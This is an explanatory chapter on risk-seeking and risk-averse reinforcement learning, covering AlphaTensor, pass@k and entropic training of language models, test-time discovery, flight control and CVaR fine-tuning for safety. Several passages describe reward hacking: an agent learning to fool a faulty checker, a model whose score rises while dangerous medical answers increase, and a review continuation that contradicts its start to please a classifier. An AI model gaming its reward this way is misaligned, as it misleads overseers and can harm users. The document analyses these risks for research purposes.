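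## Risk-seeking agents that search for exceptional results

Risk-seeking makes sense when failed attempts do almost no harm and one excellent result is enough. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of scientific discovery, where an agent looking for a better algorithm can safely throw away its poor solutions. A robot that wrecks itself in a failed attempt does not meet the first condition.

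### When only the best attempt counts

Suppose policy A always scores 5, while policy B scores 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The table compares them under several criteria.

| Criterion | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 2 | A |
| Mean of the best of 2 attempts | 5 | 3.8 | A |
| Mean of the best of 3 attempts | 5 | 5.4 | B |
| Mean of the best of 10 attempts | 5 | 13.0 | B |
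| Entropic measure, λ = 0.1 | 5 | 4.94 | A |
| Entropic measure, λ = 0.5 | 5 | 15.4 | B |
| Upper-tail CVaR, α = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Upper-tail CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 20 | B |

B fails in all ten attempts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the best of its ten returns averages 0.65 × 20 = 13.0. The entropic measure gives good returns exponentially more weight when λ is positive, and an agent that maximizes it chooses B once λ exceeds about 0.101.

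Over ten attempts, mixing the two choices works better than using B every time. Using A once and B nine times guarantees at least 5 and raises the average best score to 14.2. Even an agent that must follow the same random policy in every attempt does best by picking A about a tenth of the time, which gives an average best score of 13.6. An agent that maximizes its best score can therefore benefit from varying its choices, whereas one that maximizes its mean score should always use A.

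### AlphaTensor and the upper tail

AlphaTensor, a system that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It treated the search as a game in which each move adds one multiplication and loses one point, so a higher return means a faster algorithm. Its critic predicted quantiles of the return, as QR-DQN does. When AlphaTensor searched for its next move, it valued positions by the average of the quantiles above the 75% level, which is roughly the upper-tail CVaR at α = 0.25.

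AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, while the previous best method used 49. It did not improve on 49 in ordinary arithmetic. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model to rewrite earlier programs and keeps the good ones, so its result did not depend on a learned return distribution.

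Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that an agent with a stock, the running record of its past rewards, can optimise the upper-tail CVaR of a whole episode. For a fixed policy, the formula is

upper-tail CVaR at α = the minimum over b of b + (1/α) × E[max(return − b, 0)]

Here b is a threshold, and max(return − b, 0) is the surplus above it. Unlike the planner for ordinary CVaR, this one minimises over the threshold while maximising over the policy, so swapping the order of the two steps needs a proof. The theorem lets the planner first find the highest possible mean surplus for every threshold and then pick the threshold that minimises the formula.

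Reaching that value can require a random policy. At α = 0.4, policies A and B both have an upper-tail CVaR of 5, but the theorem gives 7.5, at a threshold of 10/3. An agent can get 7.5 by picking A in a third of episodes and B in the rest. The best 40% of its episodes then consist of the 6.7% that return 20 and the 33.3% that return 5. A and B have the same mean surplus at the threshold of 10/3, so a planner that always picks the same one gets only 5. Mixing policies like this never raises ordinary CVaR above that of the better policy.

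### Training language models for the best of k answers

A language model is also a policy. It writes a response to a prompt one token at a time, sampling each token from the probabilities it has learned. When the model is trained on mathematics, a program checks its final answer and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Standard training raises the average reward, but researchers often judge the trained model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. When rewards can take other values, the corresponding measure is max@k, the expected value of the highest reward among k responses.

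The simplest way to train for max@k is to split responses into groups of k and reward every response in a group with the group's highest reward. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call the resulting fault hitchhiking: a wrong response earns a reward because it shares a group with a correct one. Their method gives each response its own weight. If the model solves a problem with probability w, then

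pass@k = 1 − (1 − w)^k

and a small change in w changes pass@k by k(1 − w)^(k−1) times as much. Training for pass@k is therefore ordinary training in which each correct response has this weight. With k = 10, the weight is 9.1 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.02 for one that it solves half the time. The model gains little from practising a problem that it would almost certainly solve within ten attempts. For max@k, the weight of a response depends on how much it would raise the highest reward among k − 1 others.

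The weights do not help with problems the model almost never solves. At w = 0.1%, a batch of 16 responses has a 98% chance of containing no correct response to reinforce.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Their method beat the group reward on all five, and the group reward did worse at larger k, as one would expect from hitchhiking. On AIME 2024 competition problems, training with k = 1 gave the best pass@1, and k = 8 gave the best pass@8. The designer therefore has to know how many attempts the user can make and check.

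Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use the entropic measure instead. For each prompt, they sample several responses and weight each by

(1/λ) × (exp(λ × reward) / average of exp(λ × reward) − 1)

At λ = 2, if only one of 16 responses is correct, that response has a weight of 2.1, compared with 0.94 in ordinary training. If only one is wrong, that response has a weight of −0.43 instead of −0.94. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and penalizes occasional mistakes on easy ones less. The weight never becomes zero while the responses have different rewards, unlike the pass@k weight, which Zhang and colleagues estimate as zero when k = 8 and ten or more of 16 responses are correct.

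A test with 100 actions shows why this can help. The best action had a reward of 1, and rewards in another region of actions peaked at 0.6. Jiang and colleagues started the policy at the lower peak, much as a language model starts with a strong preference for certain responses from its earlier training. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with λ of at least 4 reached 1. They also proved that an ordinary update can lower the probability of the best action, and that a large enough λ prevents this. Beyond some point, increasing λ further makes the improvement smaller.

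The table shows average results on six sets of mathematics problems. GRPO is the standard method, which compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Model | Before training: pass@1 | GRPO: pass@1 | λ = 2: pass@1 | Before training: pass@32 | GRPO: pass@32 | λ = 2: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% | 21.4% | 21.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% | 26.6% | 28.6% | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
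| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% | 27.7% | 30.3% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

Risk-seeking training improved pass@32 by three to five points without a real loss in pass@1. On the 7B model, two methods designed for pass@k reached a higher pass@32 than risk-seeking training (49.8% and 51.0%), but their pass@1 was about two points lower. For two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the untrained version still solved more problems than the risk-seeking version when given a very large number of attempts.

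### Training a model on a single problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on one open problem and keep only the best solution it produces. Training usually covers many problems to prepare the model for new ones, but here the final policy doesn't matter, so a low average score is acceptable. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and costs about $500 per problem.

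TTT-Discover also maximises an entropic objective, but it adjusts λ for every group of 64 attempts. A fixed λ is hard to choose because improvements are tiny late in training. At λ = 2, an attempt with a reward 0.01 above the others would then get only 2% more weight than each of them. A much larger λ would make early training unstable, because a single lucky attempt would dominate the update. TTT-Discover therefore fixes how unequal the weights may be. It increases λ until the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights reaches log 2, the value it would have if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally. If one attempt is better than 63 equally good ones, it gets about 31% of the weight, whether its lead is large or small. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the weights either, because λ adjusts to compensate.

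Each attempt can start from an earlier solution. To choose a starting point, the method evaluates each earlier solution by the best result, rather than the average, of the attempts that started directly from it. The table shows the results from January 2026, with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model for comparison.

| Task | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
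|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
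| Geometry programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a record on five of these six tasks. On the last, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with the same number of attempts came close, at 0.70.

To see how much the objective contributed, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the H100 task with parts of the method removed.

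| Version | Best running time, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Fixed λ = 2 | 1,484 |
| Ordinary average reward | 1,986 |
| No training, but earlier solutions reused | 2,061 |
| Full objective, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |

Maximising the average reward worked hardly better than not training at all, so risk-seeking seems to have mattered a lot. Reusing earlier solutions mattered even more. But each version was run only once, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that the weaker versions might improve with more tuning.

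### Luck, sampling and ignorance

The spread that a risk-seeking method favours can come from randomness in the environment (as with policy B), the policy's own random choices, or the agent's uncertainty about an action's value.

Risk-seeking concerns randomness in the environment, so even an agent that knows everything about A and B should use B for nine of its ten attempts if it can keep the best result.

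When returns vary only because the policy samples its actions, a perfect policy's returns would not vary. For example, a model that always wrote a correct proof would score 100% on both pass@1 and pass@32. In this case, weighting the best responses more heavily is a training method, useful because an imperfect model might otherwise settle too early on a mediocre solution.

Optimism about an unknown value is a method of exploration. Suppose a risk-neutral agent knows that option A gives a reward of 5 but has never tried option B. It may assume that B is good and try it many times, until it learns that B averages 2 and returns to A. A risk-seeking agent would stay with B even after learning its average. The two agents may behave the same way at first, so an observer cannot tell them apart from their early behaviour.

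*Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) derives exploration from the chance to retry. In one example, exactly one of two actions gives a reward of 1, and the agent believes with 75% probability that it is the second. With a single attempt, the agent should always choose the second. If it has two attempts and only the better one counts, the best random policy chooses the second action 75% of the time, which raises the expected result from 0.75 to 0.81. Once the agent knows which action gives the reward, the best policy is to choose it every time, however many attempts remain.

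Nishimori and colleagues' learning method, RePPO, allows the number of attempts to be fractional, such as 1.2. In four simplified Atari games, settings of 1.2 and 1.4 beat versions of PPO that received a bonus for acting randomly. In Craftax, a large survival game, a setting of 1.2 earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, about the same as the best version of PPO with a bonus (11.85%) and more than PPO without one (9.31%). RePPO uses changes in its critic's estimates during training as a substitute for a direct measure of the agent's ignorance, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour in these games looked more like random variation than a targeted search for information.

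Two follow-ups to TTT-Discover add exploration because strongly weighting the best attempts can make the model abandon promising ideas early. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, found that after six rounds of training with the original method, a single type of algorithm made up 82–93% of the correct solutions. They trained five variants of the model together. An attempt earns a bonus where the variants predict different continuations, but not where they agree that several are plausible. An extra term in the training objective keeps the variants different. Without it, they became identical within two rounds and the bonus fell to almost nothing.

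The new method's best reward was higher on three of four problems and slightly lower on the fourth. Its largest gain was in packing 26 circles into a square, where the sum of the radii rose from 2.6302 to 2.6359, matching the best known result. Diversity clearly increased, but the gains in reward were small, and each method was run only once per problem.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal, the error of a small network that learns to predict how each piece of text will change the language model's internal state. The model receives a bonus where this error is large, but only if it has just chosen something other than its most probable continuation. The table compares CURIO's averages over three runs with those of TTT-Discover on the same models. The goal of the Hadamard task is to find a matrix with a large determinant whose entries are all 1 or −1.

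| Model size | Hadamard: TTT-Discover | Hadamard: with curiosity | Erdős bound: TTT-Discover | Erdős bound: with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.5809 | 0.6048 | 0.380995 | 0.380932 |
| 14 billion | 0.5864 | 0.6061 | 0.380979 | 0.380919 |
| 235 billion | 0.7846 | 0.9284 | 0.380918 | 0.380880 |

Feng and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, and for most tasks they chose the bonus strength by testing on those same tasks. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some of these tasks. Poor prediction can come from the limits of the small network, which weakens it as evidence of a useful idea.

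### Learned distributions and reweighted samples

Few of these methods learn a return distribution, although all of them favour good outcomes in some way.

| Method | What it learns about returns | How it favours good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Quantiles of the return | Averages the upper quantiles |
| Ávila Pires and colleagues | The whole return distribution | Upper-tail CVaR |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing beyond the sampled rewards | Weights for pass@k or max@k |
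| Jiang and colleagues | Nothing beyond the sampled rewards | Entropic weights, fixed λ |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Nothing beyond the sampled rewards | Entropic weights, adaptive λ |
| Riaz and colleagues | Nothing beyond the sampled rewards | Entropic weights, bonus for disagreement |
| Feng and colleagues | Nothing beyond the sampled rewards | Entropic weights, bonus for surprise |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Mean returns | Best of several hypothetical attempts |

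A language model that writes 64 complete solutions to one problem already has 64 samples from its reward distribution, so a critic that predicts that distribution would add little. AlphaTensor, however, had to evaluate unfinished algorithms in the middle of a game, so it needed to predict what each position could still lead to. Predicting a distribution let it evaluate positions by their best outcomes instead of their average.

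### The price of chasing the best result

The obvious drawback is lower average quality. Policy B averages 2 where A would have earned 5, and a user who sees only one answer gets no benefit from the best of ten. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, average reward rose more slowly during training as λ increased. Compared with GRPO, 8% of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3% went the other way. But 3% went from always solved to mostly solved, and only 1% did the reverse.

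A more serious problem arises when the reward is wrong. Suppose policy C produces only useless solutions, but a faulty checker gives one in a hundred of them a score of 20. Its average measured score is 0.2, so a risk-neutral agent ignores it. At λ = 0.5, its entropic score is 10.8, more than twice that of A, so a risk-seeking agent would learn to produce whatever fools the checker.

Ordinary measurement noise has a similar effect. If 25,600 solutions are equally good and their measured scores follow a bell curve around the true value, the highest score will be about four standard deviations too high, and this error grows with the number of attempts.

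The risk of selecting a result because of noise depends on the task. Anyone can check the bound from an Erdős construction by evaluating a formula, so the score has no noise. Running times are less reliable. In a second programming task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their programs on three machines with the same type of AMD chip, and a different program was fastest on each. None of the programs was better than the best human program by a statistically significant margin.

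A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. The matrix competition's organisers noted that the winning program stores some numbers at lower precision, which the rules allow but which could cause errors in full workloads. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the cell data result, cautioned that a better score may not lead to new biological insights.

A designer can remove the error caused by noise by measuring the winner again with fresh data, because the luck that made it look best will not repeat. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did something similar when they submitted their contest programs to the official hidden tests and tried the cell data method on two datasets not used in training. However, measuring again with the same faulty checker would not expose policy C if the checker always makes the same mistake on the same solution.

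## Cautious agents in robots, aircraft, markets and language models

Researchers have tried risk-averse training on flight control, legged robots, gas trading and language models. Few of these agents have been used outside simulation. In some studies, the main improvement came from the distributional critic, not from caution.

### Flight control

Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, trained agents to steer a simulated Cessna Citation II research jet. A hundred times a second, the agent receives its errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, the aircraft's rotation rates and the angle at which the wing meets the air. It then sets the elevator, ailerons and rudder. It does not receive the airspeed or altitude, although both affect how the aircraft responds. The reward penalises only deviations from the commanded attitude, with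 no separate penalty for stalling.

The agents use the DSAC algorithm of Ma and colleagues with a critic like IQN's. The cautious version applies the Wang measure with η = 0.5, which weights a one-in-a-thousand outcome at about five times its true probability. The baseline is SAC, which learns only mean returns. Seres and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind.

| Agent | Mean return | Standard deviation | Tracking error |
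|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | −149 | 177 | 12.5 |
| DSAC, risk-neutral | −122 | 32 | 12.4 |
| DSAC, risk-averse | −118 | 31 | 12.0 |

The spread of returns fell by 82% with either version of DSAC, so the reduction came from the distributional critic. The differences in mean return could easily be due to chance.

In a separate test, in which the agent had to raise the nose until the aircraft was close to a stall, the risk-averse agent flew more safely than the risk-neutral one. After 60 seconds, the commanded pitch rose to 45 degrees, which the aircraft cannot reach without stalling. The risk-neutral agent kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent kept climbing steadily, but its return was lower because it stopped following the command. This was a single manoeuvre in a simulator with perfect sensors, and the agents had trained on flights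 of only 30 seconds.

Seres and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether a wide predicted distribution comes from randomness or from lack of data, because a safe controller should avoid both. But a lack of data does not always widen the distribution.

Later work at Delft has moved towards adaptation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* introduces a version of DSAC that uses the uncertainty in predicted returns to improve learning and safety. *Safe & Intelligent Control* (Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen, 2025) combines DSAC with a second algorithm that adjusts the controller in real time to tolerate faults.

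### Robots and real hardware

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) tested a cautious agent on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal. Their critic predicts a distribution of returns, and a risk measure turns that distribution into the single value that the PPO algorithm needs. Adjusting one parameter shifts the robot from cautious to bold behaviour without changing the reward. The behaviour carried over from simulation to the robot.

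Choi and colleagues also tested their navigation policy on a real robot, over a few trips along an office corridor. Such trials can show that a cautious policy still works on a real machine, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate.

### Trading natural gas

The option-hedging agents described earlier trained on simulated prices. Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used historical data from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic and the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The data contain 1,141 features for each futures contract on each trading day. They compared C51, QR-DQN and IQN with four versions of DQN, which learns only mean returns, and with the data supplier's model, which predicts whether the price will rise or fall.

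C51 outperformed the classical reinforcement learning agents by more than 32%, but that figure measures trading performance rather than the size of the worst losses, so it isn't evidence of caution. A separate experiment trained the distributional agents to maximise CVaR. The C51 and IQN agents took less risk at lower α and more at higher α, as intended, while QR-DQN was less predictable.

Historical prices show only one way events could have gone. Six years contain about 1,500 trading days, so the worst 1% is about 15 days, and several of them may belong to the same crisis. An agent that copes well with those days may have just learned how that crisis unfolded.

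### The tail of a language model's returns

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token. A reward model, usually a network trained on people's comparisons of responses, scores the finished text. Designers seldom discount rewards, so the return is the score of the response or conversation. Most training also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, which keeps the text fluent. The lower tail consists of the lowest-scoring responses, which designers hope are the harmful ones.

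Static risk is less difficult to handle here because the state already contains everything that has happened, so the policy can take the past into account without a separate stock.

But the designer has to choose how to define the tail, because the score depends on both the prompt and the model's random choice of words. Suppose that harmful responses score −10 and harmless ones score 0. One prompt in 100 is provocative and leads to a harmful response half the time, while the other prompts do so once in 1,000 responses. If the designer pools all responses, the CVaR at α = 0.01 is about −6, and the provocative prompts account for 83% of it. If the designer instead computes the CVaR for each prompt and averages the results, it is −1.09, and the ordinary prompts account for 91%. Training on the pooled tail therefore concentrates on provocative prompts, while training on the average concentrates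 on rare failures in everyday use.

### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) pool the responses. They trained GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue possibly toxic text without toxicity. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers score the responses.

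Training starts from a model fine-tuned on positive or harmless text and at first uses every response. The method then gradually shrinks each batch to the fraction α with the lowest scores, much as Greenberg and colleagues gradually lowered α. It updates the model on these responses with PPO, which simplifies the CVaR gradient by comparing each response with a critic's prediction instead of with the VaR.

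The table gives average scores for responses to the worst prompts in the test data. Higher is better.

| Task | GPT-2 | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw online comments | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film-review scores are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5 over three training runs. With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

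According to Chaudhary and colleagues, the risk-averse model also earned a higher average reward than the ordinary one over all prompts. Its perplexity was slightly worse, meaning that it assigned a lower probability to a fixed set of well-written texts. On film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

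The "tail" in these results is a set of difficult prompts. The scores show that the typical response to these prompts improved, but they don't measure how often the model gives a terrible response to an ordinary prompt.

### One model for many levels of risk

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, let the user choose α after training. Their objective computes a CVaR for each prompt and averages them. During training, the method draws a random α for each prompt, and a second network predicts the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's CVaR formula.

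The model can receive α as words in the prompt or through its parameters. In the preferred version, a small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, the model in the main experiments, and 8% to the training time. Putting α in the prompt gave less reliable control.

Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used values in between. The table gives the CVaR of two scores: a safety score based on 19 categories of harm, and the probability that a continued film review is positive.

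| Model | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Original model, α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Older method, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Older method, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Older method, separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
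| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performed almost as well as separate models trained for each α with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. A larger language model, used to judge safety, rated the separate models' responses safer in 52% to 56% of comparisons.

On the safety task, though, a designer could have kept the most cautious setting throughout, because the model trained at α = 0.1 beat the one trained at α = 0.9 even on the score at α = 0.8. There was a trade-off on the film reviews, but those scores had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3 over five runs.

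The mathematics of the objective suggests a reason. For a response y to a prompt x, the training objective uses

G = r − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest mean of G is well known:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r/β)/Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this policy into the first formula gives every response the same penalised reward, G = β log Z, so the CVaR equals the mean at every α. No policy has a higher mean, and a policy's CVaR cannot exceed its mean, so this policy is the best at every α.

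The risk setting would therefore have no effect on an ideal model. The scores in the table still differ between levels of α for the same model because they leave out the penalty. Any useful control must come from the limits of real networks and their training, and those limits may differ in a larger model.

Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α, and they warn that a user could raise it to make a model less careful. For medical, legal or emergency use, they recommend restricting its range, logging the chosen settings, and using safety filters and human oversight. The smallest α they trained with was 0.1, so the tail covered one response in ten rather than only rare disasters.

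### Sampling bad responses on purpose

Ordinary training directly reduces the probability of a bad response only when the model writes that response during training. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad responses and so has fewer to learn from. Those that remain still matter at scale, because a failure that occurs once in a million responses would occur about 1,000 times in a billion.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to write the bad responses. Their method is called RePULSe. The second model aims to produce each response with probability proportional to

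probability under the main model × exp(−b × reward)

Suppose one in 10,000 of the main model's responses has a reward of −5 and the rest have a reward of 0. With b = 1, the second model should write the bad response 1.5% of the time, and with b = 2, 69% of the time. Importance weights correct for the second model's imperfect match to this target. The main model then receives two updates together, the usual one to raise its average reward and another to make the bad responses less likely. Both models train at the same time, so the second keeps searching for bad responses that the main model still writes.

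RePULSe needs only a reward model, not the controllable simulator that Greenberg and colleagues used, but it does not optimise CVaR. Its designer directly sets the balance between the two updates.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would produce a word from a list of offensive words. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

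The larger tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with responses of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with responses of up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts included ordinary and adversarial ones. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the first model or −7 for the second. RePULSe offered a better trade-off than standard training between average return (including the penalty for drift) and the share of bad responses, although for the smaller model this held only where bad responses were already rare. In a test with ten prompts, it also appeared to resist an automated attack better. RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model as the other methods, to keep the amount of computing comparable.

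That comparison depends on training for long enough. With a weaker penalty for drift, the models were further from their final performance, and standard training with twice as many updates did much better. The method may also work less well on a model that is already well behaved, because the second model then has few bad responses to learn from. The second model is also a risk, because someone could steal or leak a capable model trained to write harmful text.

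These tests are too small to measure failures as rare as the one-in-a-million case. Zhao and colleagues drew 50,000 test responses from each trained version of the smaller model and 10,000 from each version of the larger one. Even 50,000 responses without a failure would only show that the failure probability is below about one in 17,000.

### Critics that predict quantiles

Distributional critics for language models have so far served a different purpose, coping with unreliable rewards. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic that predicts 200 quantiles of the return at every token and averages them over three output heads. The training loss has several terms for the tails, one of which penalises the lower tail only if it is wider than the target's and the upper tail only if it is narrower.

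DVPO updates the policy using the average of the quantiles of its estimates of how good each token was, so the policy has no preference for avoiding low returns. The tail terms change what the critic learns. The critic tends to make the bad tail look compact, so it may be unreliable as a source of warnings.

The successor, *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the list of quantiles with a flow critic. The researchers used both methods to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics or science questions. To imitate unreliable rewards, they treated the model's most common answer to each question as correct, even when it was wrong. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, and its PPO and GRPO results come from the first paper.

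| Training data | Before | PPO | GRPO | DVPO | DFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34.6% | 34.7% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| Science | 34.6% | 37.3% | 35.8% | 39.6% | 40.3% |

In dialogue, DFPO's main benefit was that the model didn't get worse during training. The model scored 86.3% before this training. After 1,000 steps, it scored 87.3% with DFPO, 61.6% with PPO and 27.8% with GRPO.

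It is unclear how much the tail terms help. Setting DVPO's risk interval to zero lowered its average after science training from 39.6% to 36.4%, but about half of this drop came from one competition test with 30 problems. In DFPO, adding the tail terms accounted for only 0.5 points of the 5.6-point total gain in the average. Both papers measure accuracy and task completion, but neither tests whether the model produces fewer harmful responses.

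### When a better tail is not safer

A risk measure is calculated from returns alone, so it can only protect against harm that lowers the return. Suppose a medical assistant gives 1,000 answers. Ten are correct but rude and score −5. The other 990 score +1, including one that politely recommends a dangerous dose. At α = 0.01, the CVaR is −5. If training makes the ten rude answers polite but makes five of them recommend a dangerous dose, the CVaR rises to +1 even though the number of dangerous answers rises from one to six. A smaller α would not help, because the dangerous answers are not in the tail.

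Chaudhary and colleagues give a milder example, a film review that begins by calling the film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model continues the review by saying the acting "was fantastic", and its text scores much higher than the ordinary model's. The classifier that assigns the scores measures sentiment, so it rewards the positive continuation even though it contradicts the start of the review.

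The lower tail also contains responses that are merely useless. Zhao and colleagues found nonsense and irrelevant text among low-scoring outputs, so they set a very low threshold to isolate the worst ones, though this missed others. At α = 0.1, much of a cautious model's training might go toward making dull answers more relevant.

A cautious agent can avoid a harm that its reward omits if that harm tends to come with low or unpredictable rewards. In the flight study, the reward covered only tracking, but flying near a stall also made tracking unpredictable, so the cautious agent avoided stalling. If a language model's reward comes from a toxicity classifier, caution doesn't protect against dangerous advice given in a calm tone, because the classifier has no toxic language to detect.

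Liu and colleagues also checked their results with a second judge, which helps, but that judge was another language model and, like the cost model, scored only safety. A model that gave safe but useless answers could have scored well with both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement and suggest a better test, in which people rate many responses to each prompt and researchers average the worst ratings.

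### Limits on a separate cost

A designer can measure harm separately from the reward and set a limit on it. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trains the language model to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below the limit. The weight on harm rises when average harm exceeds the limit and falls when average harm is below it.

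Chaudhary and colleagues object to limiting the average cost, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose a harmless response has a cost of −1, a severely harmful one has a cost of 100, and the limit is 0. If one response in 200 is severely harmful, the average cost is about −0.5, which is within the limit. The mean cost of the worst 1% of responses, which is the CVaR at that level, is 49.5, so the model would exceed a limit of 0 on CVaR.

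The negative costs cause much of this problem. If harmful responses have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, the average cost is the probability of harm, and harmless responses can't offset harmful ones. Limiting the average cost to 0.001 then allows one harmful response in 1,000. CVaR is more useful when some harms are far worse than others.

The two approaches therefore serve different needs, and a designer can combine them by limiting the CVaR of a separate cost. A separate cost distinguishes a refusal from a dangerous answer, which may have the same low score under a single reward. A limit also lets the designer set how much harm is acceptable, whereas maximising CVaR at α = 0.1 only makes the worst tenth of outcomes as good as possible through training. However, the designer has to train two preference models instead of one, as Chaudhary and colleagues point out.

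Neither approach can detect a harm that its scoring model misses. If the cost model gives the polite but dangerous medical answer a cost of 0, the assistant can keep recommending the dose and stay within any cost limit.
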